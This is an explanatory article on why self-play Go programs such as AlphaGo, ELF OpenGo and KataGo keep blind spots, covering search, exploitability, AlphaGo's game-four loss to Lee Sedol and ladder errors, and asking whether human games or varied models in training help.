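# Blind spots in superhuman game-playing AI, and whether human play or varied models in training reduce them

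## How self-play programs learn and how a mistake can survive

In self-play, a game-playing program generates its own training data by playing against itself. Programs that learn this way now play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, at least ten years before specialists expected such a result, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020). AlphaGo had learned partly from games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaZero (2017), started from random play and used no human games. The open-source Go program KataGo (2019) follows the same method, with many changes that make training more efficient.

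Such programs can still have blind spots, which are kinds of positions that a program systematically misjudges despite its general strength. KataGo has at least one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. It wins most of their games, yet human amateurs can beat it. Two obvious possible remedies are to include human play in the training and to train with a variety of models. Whether either should work depends on how an error can survive millions of practice games.

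### The rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines, though researchers often use a 9 by 9 board to save computation. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. Players also use "group" for nearby stones that work together without touching. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's connected stones captures them all and removes them from the board.

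A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone played in either one would have no liberties. In a cyclic group, the stones form a closed loop around other stones. It is captured like any other group, but counting its liberties means following the whole loop. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one for every point they occupy or surround, and the second player typically gets 7.5 extra to compensate for moving second.

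### The training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described the AlphaZero loop, which KataGo follows in outline. A neural network takes a board position *s* and returns two outputs. The policy output **p** gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the value output *v* estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). AlphaZero computes both outputs with a single network, although people usually speak of a policy network and a value network.

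Before each move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations from the current position. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation moves down the tree, favoring moves with a high average value so far, a high policy probability and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds the position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the averages of the moves that led there. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives the example of a network that initially favors a move that wins a pawn. The early simulations follow that move, but if they find a reply that wins a piece for the opponent, the move's average drops and later simulations try other moves.

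After the last simulation the program counts the visits to each move at the root of the tree. As shares of the total, these counts form a new list of probabilities, **π**. It is usually a better guide than **p**, because it takes account of what happened after each move. The program draws its move from **π**, the other side does the same with the same network, and the game runs to its end, where the rules supply the outcome *z* (+1, 0 or −1). Every position of the game then becomes a training example consisting of *s*, **π** and *z*. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

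$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term is large when the value estimate is far from the actual result. The middle term is large when the policy gives little probability to moves that the search visited often, and the last term keeps the parameters small. So the policy network learns to imitate the search, and the value network learns to predict results. The updated network then plays the next games, and its search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero repeated this cycle for 34 hours and 21 million games of Go.

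*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) points out that search improves the policy only as long as the value network's estimates inside the tree are accurate enough. The search is also selective, so it can miss an important move. Plaat explains that conventional chess programs try all moves because a harmless-looking one can start a deep attack, whereas Monte Carlo tree search works by sampling, "deliberately missing moves". Silver and colleagues see a compensating advantage in their search, which averages many evaluations so that the network's errors tend to cancel, while a conventional search passes the largest single error up to the root. But if the network misjudges every position of a certain kind in the same way, averaging its evaluations of those positions leaves the error about as large.

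### Exploitability

A program's strength is usually given as a rating, which summarises its results against a range of opponents. Exploitability instead measures how much lower a fixed player's payoff is against its most damaging opponent than it would be if both sides played perfectly. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) formally defines it this way for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

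In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, perfect play on both sides yields 0 on average. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses to an opponent who always chooses paper by an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Choosing each move a third of the time reduces exploitability to 0.

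Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability, because the game has roughly 10^172 possible states. Researchers instead train an adversary, a program whose only task is to beat one fixed victim, and use its results as a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the adversary fails, that is only weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit, since a better adversary may exist.

In a game that ends in a win or a loss, one flaw that an opponent can reach at will is enough to push a program's exploitability close to its maximum. Exploitability therefore does not measure how many blind spots a program has, and a developer who repairs nine out of ten such flaws may barely reduce it. A program can gain rating, or learn to repel one known attack, and remain almost as exploitable as before. It can also lose several blind spots with no visible change in its rating if its usual opponents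 never reached them.

### Why self-play should correct itself, and where it does not

In principle, self-play corrects a program's mistakes because its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is. Suppose the value network rates a group as safe when a precise sequence would capture it. Eventually the opposing copy should play that sequence and win, so the outcome *z* contradicts the network's estimate *v*. Training then lowers the estimate for that position and similar ones, and the policy network learns the capturing moves from the search. This makes the opponent better able to find the next error.

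Wang and colleagues, who developed an attack on KataGo, accept that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train the program to resist them. They also note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each of these strategies has zero exploitability.

Self-play won't necessarily expose a mistake sooner or later, because both players use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, it also rates an attack on that group as hopeless. The attacker's policy therefore gives the capturing move little probability, the search gives it few visits, and play moves to another part of the board. The training data then contains no example of the capture, only games in which the group survived, which seem to confirm that it was safe.

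Trudeau and Bowling describe the value network's output, *v*, as an estimate of the expected outcome under the program's current policy, which means it predicts the results of games the program plays against itself. If both sides overlook the same attack every time, that prediction is accurate even though the judgement of the position is wrong, so the loss function registers no error.

Self-play does produce wrong labels of this kind. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared self-play results in Connect Four with an oracle that gives the result of perfect play. In some positions that the oracle scored as lost, the player to move went on to win because the opponent missed the winning continuation. The value network then trains on a lost position labeled as a win. The measured rate of such errors was 0.144 for standard AlphaZero and 0.174 for a variant with an auxiliary training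 signal, though only in this one small game. Many such labels presumably improve as the opponent does, but they stay wrong where the opponent never learns to punish the error.

The effect of missing data shows up even in tic-tac-toe. Unverzagt (2023), in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, observes that a program that plays both sides perfectly never encounters the positions that follow a bad move, so it may fail to punish one. Unverzagt trained MuZero, a descendant of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, in two ways. With ordinary training, a fully trained network made about 340 (± 80) bad decisions when tested on every possible decision in the game. In the other version, each training game began with deliberately loosened play and switched back to normal play at a random moment, and the value network still learned only from normal play.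 This reduced the count to 0.8. Ordinary training already included AlphaZero's random exploration noise, so that kind of noise was not enough to prevent the errors. Unverzagt does not claim to have solved the KataGo case, and some of the errors may come from MuZero's learned model rather than from unvisited positions.

AlphaZero's designers encouraged exploration in two ways. They added random noise to the policy probabilities at the root of each search, and they let the program choose moves in proportion to their visit counts instead of always playing the most visited one. Trudeau and Bowling find that this provides little exploration in the later stages of a game. Every game starts from the normal opening position, and in the version they describe, the program samples its moves only early in the game and then plays the most visited one. More randomness would reach more positions, but it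 would also fill the training data with weaker games.

The search can also try a good move and drop it too soon. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, reports from informal tests that noise could bring up a good move which the network then evaluated badly, so the search abandoned it and the move stayed undiscovered. Wu's remedy guarantees any root move that has received at least one visit a minimum of √(2*PN*) visits, where *P* is the move's probability after the noise and *N* is the total number of visits so far. For a move with a probability of 1 percent in a search of 800 visits, the minimum is four. Four visits may reveal a short tactic, but they are unlikely to reveal a capture that needs a dozen accurate moves if the network also rates most of those moves poorly.

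Other developers change where self-play games begin. A seeded game starts from a chosen position instead of the normal opening position. Trudeau and Bowling's program Go-Exploit takes its starting positions from an archive of earlier positions, and it learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a system that starts roughly half of its games after a short random opening and the rest from archived positions with interesting alternatives left to explore.

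In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the positions more deliberately, restarting games where the program's evaluation differed most from the eventual outcome. They call this gap regret and measure it as the squared difference between the search value and *z*, averaged from that position to the end of the game. The method raised an already well-trained 9 by 9 Go program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3 to 78.2 percent. Continued training with plain AlphaZero or Go-Exploit brought no gain.

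The comparison with the two baselines is convincing evidence that the method produces a stronger program. The method is good at training repeatedly on errors that self-play has already exposed, but its definition of regret is a problem for shared blind spots. Regret compares the network's evaluation with the result of the program's own self-play. If both sides misjudge a position in the same way and then play it out as the network expected, the regret is close to zero, so the method does not prioritize returning to that position.

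### Answering the latest opponent or the average one

Self-play can also fail when the players know every possible move. Suppose a developer trains each new rock-paper-scissors player to beat the previous one. If the first always plays rock, the second learns to always play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. A developer who tracks only the win rate against the previous version would see a 100% win rate each time, but every generation has an exploitability of 1 because the next one beats it in every round. Results are called non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. The cyclic attack on KataGo is the main evidence that they also occur in strong Go play.

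The classical fix is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, a player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the name comes from pretending that the opponent follows a fixed strategy, when the opponent is also adapting. Also in 1951, Julia Robinson proved that the exploitability of the players' average strategies goes to zero in two-player zero-sum games.

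The path of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors is known exactly. If ties go to rock first and then to paper, a player chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the counts after 9*k*² rounds as 3*k*² − 2*k* for rock, 3*k*² for paper and 3*k*² + 2*k* for scissors. The exploitability of the average strategy then works out to 2/(9*k*).

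| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.111 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 |

A tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds, and this is one of the easy games. Wang constructs a game with ten options per player in which the gap closes even more slowly. The guarantee can fail altogether outside zero-sum games. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reran a game that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964. The equilibrium gives each option one third, but after 100,000 rounds one player's frequencies were 0.31, 0.60 and 0.09. Also, only the average converges. The choice in any given round is still pure rock, paper or scissors and just as exploitable, so a developer who wants the benefit has to keep the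 old strategies and play the mixture.

AlphaZero is closer to the player who answers the latest opponent, because its newest network plays both sides of every game. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the best network so far for self-play and replaced it only when a challenger won more than 55 percent of the games between them. KataGo similarly requires a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. Because both tests compare a new network only with the current one, every generation in the rock-paper-scissors cycle would pass them.

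For large games, researchers have to approximate fictitious play. Cloud and colleagues trace this work from fictitious self-play, which learns the best answer by reinforcement learning and the average by imitation, to AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program trained in a league of different agents. Robinson's theorem assumes that each player finds the best answer, which in rock-paper-scissors means comparing three options. In Go, a program has to discover it through training. If the program doesn't discover that a supposedly safe group can be captured, training against the average of a thousand past opponents that all overlook the same capture brings it no closer to doing so. Keeping old opponents in training stops the cycling, but finding an overlooked move requires some source of play in which that move occurs.

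### What human play and other models could add

Human play could be such a source, and developers can use it in training in several ways. They can train the policy network to imitate human moves, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo. This makes the search more likely to consider moves that people find natural, though later self-play may remove that preference if the value network misjudges what follows. Human games can also supply starting positions that the program would never have reached by itself. However, the program still plays both sides from those positions, and an error that both copies share can still produce a wrong result. People can also serve as opponents, which exposes the program to their replies as well as their positions, but it is hard to get enough games this way, since AlphaZero needed 21 million games of Go.

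Other models can enter training as opponents or as sources of games. An opponent with different weaknesses can play the refutation that the program's own copy overlooks, and the training data then records the program's loss. Using another program's games takes less computation, and Wu mentions that the Go project Leela Zero at various points trained on data from the stronger networks of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. In borrowed games, however, *z* is the result between two other players, so it reflects the errors they share as well as their knowledge.

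Wu's design for KataGo resembled training from human starting positions, but it used no human games. Wu randomised the training games partly to cover positions that arise from human mistakes and unusual human choices, which self-play would not reach. In 5 percent of games, for instance, the program picks between three and ten moves at random after the opening, evaluates each once and plays the best. The stated purpose was to cope with a wide range of rules, handicaps and match conditions, rather than to cure errors that both sides share. Because the network itself ranks the random candidates, its misjudgements still influence which unusual positions it practises.

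How much a collection of models can help depends on how often their errors coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four models has a certain gap with probability 0.2. If the gaps are independent, the probability that all four have it is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one in 625. Otherwise, at least one model lacks the gap and might expose it in any others that have it. If a common cause instead gives all four models the gap at once with probability 0.15, the probability of a shared gap is at least 0.15, more than ninety times as high, even though each model's individual probability of having the gap can still be 0.2.

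Suppose a developer finds the gap in one model. The probability that the other three all share it is 0.008 when the gaps are independent, but about 0.75 when they have a common cause, even with each model's own probability still at 0.2. Adding a fifth model reduces the probability that every model has the gap from 0.0016 to 0.00032 when the gaps are independent, but leaves it at 0.15 when they have a common cause. A gap that several models share because of a common cause is called a correlated blind spot.

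Networks that differ only in their random starting parameters may share blind spots because they have the same design, use the same kind of search and train on similar self-play positions. For example, Wu notes that the convolutional layers in these networks have a limited field of view, a kind of limit that would affect every copy. He added a component to KataGo that pools information from the whole board. The best reason to expect human games to have different gaps is that people learn differently from self-play programs. But people also learn from one another's games, so an attack that no Go teacher shows to pupils may be missing from all human game records.

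## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: surprising good moves and the loss of game four

AlphaGo lost only the fourth of its five games against Lee Sedol. The loss is an early and famous example of a blind spot in a Go program of top professional strength. It happened even though AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played against itself, and had then trained against many of its own earlier versions.

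### How AlphaGo used human games

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol faced a later version with larger networks and the same basic design.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate people, using 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. The network then predicted the human move in 57 percent of new positions. DeepMind next trained a copy of it through games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that the copy would not adapt too closely to its current version. After this training, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original network.

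Even so, AlphaGo's search worked better with the weaker network's move probabilities. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people pick out a varied set of promising moves, whereas a network trained to win concentrates on the single best one. Whatever the reason, the result favors human data, because imitating human play gave the search a better list of moves to examine.

Human games were less useful for training the value network. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. For the version that played Lee, DeepMind trained the value network on fast self-play games by the complete program (Silver, Schrittwieser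 and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

AlphaGo evaluated a position by averaging the value network's estimate of who was winning with the result of a rollout, a quick game to the end in which a very simple policy chose the moves for both sides. That policy had also learned from human games, but the value network, which was more accurate, had learned only from games AlphaGo played against itself.

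### Surprising moves that were not errors

In game two, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised experts because people don't normally play it. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Go players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *David Silver* (2020), AlphaGo's lead researcher recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply, according to Plaat.

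Silver credits move 37 with winning the game. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, whose comments appear in Hassabis's match diary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), instead blamed Lee's loss on mistakes he made late in the game when he was short of time. The win alone doesn't prove that the move was good, but Silver says players now regard it as reasonable.

Other moves looked weak because observers were counting points. AlphaGo's training rewarded a win with +1 and a loss with −1, whatever the margin. Suppose one move gives a 99 percent chance of winning by half a point and another gives a 95 percent chance of winning by 20 points. AlphaGo should choose the first, which is correct by its objective even though a spectator may think it has wasted 19.5 points.

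Even the developers could not always tell during a game whether AlphaGo had made an error. In game five, AlphaGo's move 48 looked to the American professional Michael Redmond like a mistake similar to the one in game four. Silver recalls that the DeepMind team was convinced AlphaGo was misjudging the position, and realized only in the last few moves that it was winning. An expert's doubts about a move are therefore not enough to establish a blind spot. The evidence for one in game four is stronger because AlphaGo's own estimate of its chance of winning later collapsed and it lost.

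### Game four

Lee played White. Redmond told Garlock, the managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*, that Lee's approach was to take secure profit first and invade at the last minute. Lee had tried this since game two without success. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game four.

Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two opposing stones, in the center of the board. A wedge threatens to separate the stones on either side, so it often requires a precise answer. AlphaGo answered badly with move 79. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent at that point, and that the estimate dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo had played moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 before that drop.

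More poor moves followed. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily refute, and that lost points or gave up later opportunities. He connects them to AlphaGo's objective, which rewards winning but not the margin. This objective produces safe moves when the program is ahead. But once every sound move appears to lose, the program gains nothing by keeping the loss small, so it may as well play an absurd threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it.

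Besides desperation, the horizon effect may help explain AlphaGo's late blunders. A useless threat and its answer delay the bad result by two moves, which can push it beyond the part of the tree that the search examines carefully. Either way, the late blunders are not good evidence of separate blind spots, because AlphaGo was already behind when it made them. The clearest evidence of a blind spot is its play between moves 79 and 85.

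AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves. By then it estimated its chance of winning at below 20 percent, according to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a proposal for documenting reinforcement learning systems.

### How the search treats an improbable move

After the match, a post on Google's blog gave move 37 and move 78 each a probability of 1 in 10,000, and described the figure for move 37 as the chance that a human would play it. Google DeepMind's current account leaves out the reference to a human, so the figure can look like the chance that AlphaGo would choose the move. The original post attributes the figure only to "our data", but it probably came from the policy network trained on human games, which assigns a probability to every legal move. If so, the figure is the network's estimate of how likely strong online players are to play the move, rather than a count of how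 often people have played it.

AlphaGo's search used the probabilities of that network, with an adjustment to how sharply they favored the likeliest moves, so 0.0001 is a reasonable rough figure for the example below. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest sum of *Q* and *u*. *Q* is the move's average value so far, on a scale from −1 to +1, and *u* is an exploration bonus:

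$$u = c \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n}$$

*P* is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it before any search. *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and *n* is the number of visits to this move. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search favors exploration. Visits to a move reduce its bonus, and visits to other moves slowly raise it.

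Suppose two moves look equally good, with the same *Q*, but one has a prior of 0.5 and the other 0.0001. The improbable move has no visits, so its bonus is *c* × 0.0001 × √*N*. The likelier move has *n* visits and a bonus of *c* × 0.5 × √*N* / (1 + *n*). Since *c* and √*N* appear in both, the search first tries the improbable move when 0.5 / (1 + *n*) drops below 0.0001, which takes about 5,000 visits to the likelier move.

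DeepMind gave AlphaGo's speed as about 60,000 positions a second, so 5,000 visits take less than a tenth of a second. The delay is much longer if the rival move already looks good. In AlphaGo Zero, whose selection rule is almost identical, an untried move starts with a *Q* of 0, which represents an even game, while a rival with a 70 percent chance of winning has a *Q* of 0.4. If the rival keeps that value and receives nearly all the visits, the untried move's bonus has to reach about 0.4 before the search tries it. With *c* = 1 this takes about 16 million visits, or four and a half minutes at AlphaGo's speed. With *c* = 5 it takes about 650,000 visits, or eleven seconds.

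Those times apply to the position on the board, which receives every visit. If a position several moves ahead receives only one visit in a thousand, the search takes about three hours to try the same improbable move there with *c* = 5, and about three days with *c* = 1. Each player in Seoul had two hours for the whole game, plus short overtime periods.

This helps to explain how AlphaGo could find move 37 and still fail in game four. According to a comment that Plaat reproduces, AlphaGo found move 37 only after Lee had played move 36. Move 37 was then a possible next move from the current position, where even a very low prior is only a modest obstacle. AlphaGo always plays the most visited move, so once the search had tried move 37, it must have rated the move highly enough to visit it more than moves with much higher priors.

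*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* attributes AlphaGo's failure in game four to the search discarding move 78 as irrelevant because it was so unlike earlier game situations. A low prior on move 78 could explain why AlphaGo did not prepare for it, but not the mistake at move 79, because by then every simulation began with Lee's stone on the board. To choose the right reply, AlphaGo had to see what was wrong with the others. If the moves that punished those replies were several steps ahead and also had low priors, the search might have visited them too rarely. Or it might have reached the resulting positions and evaluated them badly.

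### The AlphaGo team's explanations

On the day of game four, Silver told reporters that AlphaGo had "holes in its knowledge" that were hard to predict because it improved through self-play. He added that the developers struggled to find weaknesses through internal evaluations alone, beSUCCESS reported. A strong outside opponent could push the program into positions that their tests had not reached.

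The team knew that such holes existed. In the 2020 interview, Silver says that in about one game in five before the match, AlphaGo developed what they called a delusion, a hole in its understanding of a position that persisted for tens of moves. He therefore predicted a 4–1 result, since the team thought AlphaGo was far beyond human level without a delusion and likely to lose with one.

If delusions occur independently in a fifth of games and always lead to a loss, the probability of exactly one loss in five games is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The 4–1 score fits Silver's estimate, but it would also fit a considerably higher or lower rate. Under the same assumptions, a 5–0 result had a 33 percent probability, and it would have left the same weaknesses out of public view.

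In June 2016, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, discussed the loss in a talk at Leiden University. According to a viewer's notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, he raised two possible causes as questions on his slide. The first was a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the search tree, and the second was a weakness in the value network, with too few similar positions in its training data.

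The two explanations are compatible. A search that stops before the end of a tactical sequence depends on the value network to evaluate the position it has reached. If the network's training included few similar positions, that evaluation is unreliable. Rollouts might have compensated, but they use a simple policy that is unlikely to find a sequence requiring several exact moves. More search would help the program reach the end of the sequence, and training on different positions would help the network evaluate positions like these. The talk gave no experiment that separated the two explanations.

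Huang also said that the latest version no longer had the problem. According to the notes, it now answered move 78 correctly, apparently mostly because of more training. This is evidence about only one position, and a network can learn the right answer there and still have similar weaknesses elsewhere. An audience member asked how many more such holes remained in AlphaGo's network.

### Whether move 78 works against the best defence

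Redmond called move 78 brilliant, and many players know it as "God's Touch". Later analysis suggests it probably doesn't work if Black answers correctly. Black's best reply is to threaten the new stone with capture from below. Some commentators found this reply during the match, and a strong amateur can find it with some thought.

In 2018, a Go player examined the position with an early network from Leela Zero, which used AlphaGo Zero's method and started without human games. Before move 78, Leela Zero gave Black more than an 80 percent chance of winning, and it never examined Lee's move in about 5 million simulations. After the player entered the move, the program gave the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83, when its reply first differed. It then played both sides to the end, with 2 million simulations per move, and Black won.

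Leela Zero may have been right to ignore move 78, since the best defence seems to refute it. But it also missed that defence, so the refutation is probably not why it ignored the move. Black eventually won with the same network playing both sides, which suggests that AlphaGo could still have recovered after move 79, although the network may have missed better moves for White.

This was an informal test of one small network, but it suggests that AlphaGo and Leela Zero shared a blind spot, because both chose the same poor answer. Human data may have had little to do with the error, since AlphaGo had learned from human games and Leela Zero had not, while both used similar search methods and similar kinds of network.

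A move can fail against perfect play and still exploit a particular opponent. Lee had spent three games looking for weaknesses. In game three he started a complicated ko fight (a fight over repeated captures) of a kind that Silver says no earlier Go program had handled correctly, but AlphaGo handled it perfectly. After game four, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said that Lee could now read AlphaGo better. Lee's three games of practice against AlphaGo resemble, on a small scale, how an adversary trains against one program, although nobody knows how far Lee foresaw AlphaGo's mistake.

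### AlphaGo Zero and the case for more self-play

AlphaGo Zero started from random play in 2017 and never trained on human games. Silver and colleagues report that after 36 hours it outperformed the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million self-play games, it beat that same version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

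| Version | Human games in training | Rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | 60–0 against professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The ratings come from a tournament at five seconds per move. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games.

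DeepMind also tested human data more directly by training a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict moves in human games. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The second network remained better at predicting human moves, matching them in 60.4 percent of test positions. Silver and colleagues think this suggests that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

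The experiment shows that self-play produces a stronger player than imitation does. It is weaker evidence about adding human games to self-play, because the second network learned only from human games and had far fewer games to learn from. AlphaGo Master is closer to that combination, since it used the same learning algorithm and architecture but started from human moves. Neither comparison measured blind spots, and Master's 89–11 loss doesn't isolate the effect of the human games because Master also kept handcrafted input features and rollouts.

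In the interview, Silver attributes AlphaGo's delusions to the combination of its human data, search and learning algorithm. His remedy is more self-play, and he sees AlphaGo Zero's success as a natural result of relying on self-play from the start.

More self-play may still leave weaknesses that both copies of the program share, and Silver acknowledges that fixing one error can create others. He still expects overall progress, because a program that could store every position of a two-player game in a table would eventually reach perfect play by improving on itself. A Go network can't store every position, so it has to generalize from the ones it trains on, and correcting its evaluation of one position can change its evaluation of many others.

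Random noise at the root of each search helped AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, try neglected moves during training. The noise made up a quarter of every move's prior probability. If the noise assigns 0.1 to a move with an original prior of 0.0001, the new prior is about 0.025. A competing move with an original prior of 0.5 and no noise drops to 0.375. The search then tries the improbable move after about 14 visits to the competing move instead of 5,000. But the noise applies only to the next move, so it helps less in finding a refutation that needs several improbable moves in a row.

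AlphaGo Zero's training data also changed as its preferred moves changed. It rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later replaced some with its own, and each training batch came from the latest 500,000 games. It may therefore have had little recent practice in positions that people often reach but it had learned to avoid. It learned ladders, capturing sequences that beginners study early, surprisingly late in training.

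Silver offers a testable prediction for his view: with much more computing power, the same algorithm should produce a program that beats the previous one 100–0, and another such program should do the same a few years later. Those scores would be impressive evidence of increasing strength, but little evidence about positions that the losing program never reaches. If AlphaGo Zero had a 3 percent chance of losing each game to AlphaGo Lee, it would win 100 in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so its 100–0 score makes a loss rate above 3 percent against that opponent unlikely. An opponent trained to look for one particular weakness could still beat it in most games, as later happened to KataGo even when it searched far more positions per move.

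## Ladders and the flying dagger: gaps in ordinary Go tactics and training from human positions

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, and some programs that followed its method never learned to play them reliably, although a ladder is often the first tactic a Go beginner learns. David Wu, KataGo's developer, has since repaired this gap and several others like it, some by coding the missing knowledge into the network's input and others by starting practice games from positions that people supplied.

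### Why a beginner's tactic is hard for a network

In a ladder, an attacker chases a group that has only one liberty left. To escape, the defender must add a stone, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker must fill one of them to continue the chase. The pattern then repeats one space further along the diagonal. If the chase reaches the edge of the board or other attacking stones, the attacker captures the whole group. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, the group escapes, usually leaving the attacker with too many weak stones to defend.

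One misread ladder can decide a game. A person can read a ladder by following its diagonal by eye to see what lies at the end. Wang and colleagues point out that a ladder hardly branches, but it can run for dozens of moves and depend on a stone on the opposite side of the board.

Tree search has trouble with such a long line. Suppose a ladder takes 40 moves, and at each position 80 percent of the visits go to the next ladder move and the rest go to alternatives. A search of 1,600 visits then sends an average of 1,600 × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.2 visits to the end of the ladder. The search typically reaches about 33 moves into the ladder, and four times as many visits extend it by only about six moves.

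If 90 percent of the visits to each position instead continue to the next, about 24 of the 1,600 reach the end. A network that recognizes the forced moves therefore makes a ladder much easier to read. But the search still averages those 24 visits with many evaluations from earlier in the chase, so the program depends heavily on the network to predict the outcome.

That judgement is also difficult. Each convolutional layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbors. A network with about 40 layers can carry information across the whole board, but it has to learn to follow one diagonal and disregard most other stones. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) suspect that these networks have no built-in tendency to find this kind of rule and so memorize specific situations.

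Self-play presumably produces few complete ladders to learn from, because once both players can see how a ladder will end, one of them has a good reason not to play it out.

### Ladder mistakes in ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, learned from about 20 million self-play games generated on 2,000 GPUs. Tian and colleagues assembled 100 ladder scenarios and used them to test the network at different stages of training, with 1,600 and 6,400 visits per move.

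The rate of mistakes fluctuated considerably. It generally fell while the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network, stayed constant. When the learning rate dropped, mistakes increased again before the network recovered. More search generally helped, but the network still made mistakes late in training at both search settings. Tian and colleagues conclude that it never fully mastered ladders.

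Its results against people gave little sign of this. In 2018 an earlier prototype, searching about 80,000 positions per move, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. During some of those games its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at those moments but couldn't keep it.

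Self-play ratings can hide even a general decline in skill. Tian and colleagues first rated each network by its results against the previous one, and this rating rose almost steadily. A second rating, which compared each network with a whole set of networks from the same run, showed a loss of skill between 300,000 and 400,000 training updates that the first did not show.

Ladders are also a blind spot that different models share. Wang and colleagues report ladder mistakes in many models, especially early in training and with little search, but also with thousands of visits per move. Adding another program of the same kind to training would therefore be an unreliable remedy, since it may misread the same ladders.

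### Coding the answer into the input

KataGo avoids the ladder problem with a hand-coded input feature. A separate module of ordinary program code reads out the ladders and gives the network the results along with the position, so the network doesn't have to discover the rule itself. Wang and colleagues consider the problem solved in KataGo, though they give no mistake rate to compare with ELF OpenGo's. The fix relied on a person knowing which tactic to check, but it needed no human games.

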